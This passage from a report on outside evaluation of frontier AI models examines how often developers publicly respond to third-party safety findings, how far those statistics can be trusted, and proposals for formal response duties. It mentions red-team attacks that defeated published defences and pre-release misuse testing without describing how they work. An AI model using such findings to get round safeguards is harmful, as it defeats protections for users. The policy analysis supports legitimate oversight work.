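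An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can also end a research project without going to court, by closing the researchers' account. NXP had no similar power, because it could not take back the cards that the researchers had bought. The technical safe harbour is therefore at least as important as the legal one.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The broadest evidence on this question comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on leading AI models, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and dated from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

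Most of these did not call for a response from a particular company. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that came from actual tests of an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response from the company to each.

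For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no response that met their definition. A response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Anthropic's new classifier after Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the kind of response they had in mind, because the company described the safeguard and said which outside finding had prompted it.

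The 86% could include serious flaws that companies repaired, so it does not show how many they left unrepaired. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, to avoid helping attackers, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found the flaw. The figure could also include problems the company already knew about, flaws in models it had replaced before anyone asked, and findings from the summer of 2026, which had had only a few months to produce a response.

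The figures put only loose limits on the share of findings that companies dealt with. If none of the 154 led to a repair and the 25 documented responses all worked, that share is 25 out of 179, or 14%. If the companies quietly fixed half of the 154, it rises to

(25 + 77) / 179 ≈ 57%

and if they fixed all of them it is 100%. The true share could even be below 14%, because a documented response may fail. Nasr and colleagues defeated many published defences that had stopped earlier attacks.

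The sample may also differ from outside testing as a whole. It covers only published reports, so it leaves out flaws that testers reported privately and neither side made public. Companies may have fixed those flaws more often, since they had invited many of the testers, or less often, since the public couldn't tell whether the flaws were fixed.

Casper is a committed advocate of outside evaluation. He signed the Forum's letter and co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so a finding that companies seldom respond supports his position. But he and his colleagues set the criteria for significant risk in advance, and they conclude only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response.

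Even on that reading, the result is troubling because people who use a model can seldom find out whether its developer fixed a significant flaw that outsiders reported, and outside evaluators may not know either. To measure repair directly, somebody would have to repeat the test behind each finding, ideally with a modified attack as well as the original. Outsiders could do this for models that are still publicly available, but only the developer could retest internal or withdrawn models or give someone else access to do so.

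The Belfer researchers also documented some effect on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the law requires the department to reply in writing within 90 days. The department can refuse the recommendation, but it has to give its reasons.

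Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded assessments. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter, including any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would make a senior employee accountable for the response and publish its own report on which recommendations it planned to adopt and how. Serious disputes would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the board did not resolve them.

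Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model and asked outside assessors to review its methods. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A rule requiring developers to publish such responses would not force them to fix anything, but people who rely on a model would at least know which warnings its developer had decided not to follow. The phone industry told its customers less than this about CMEA before 1997.
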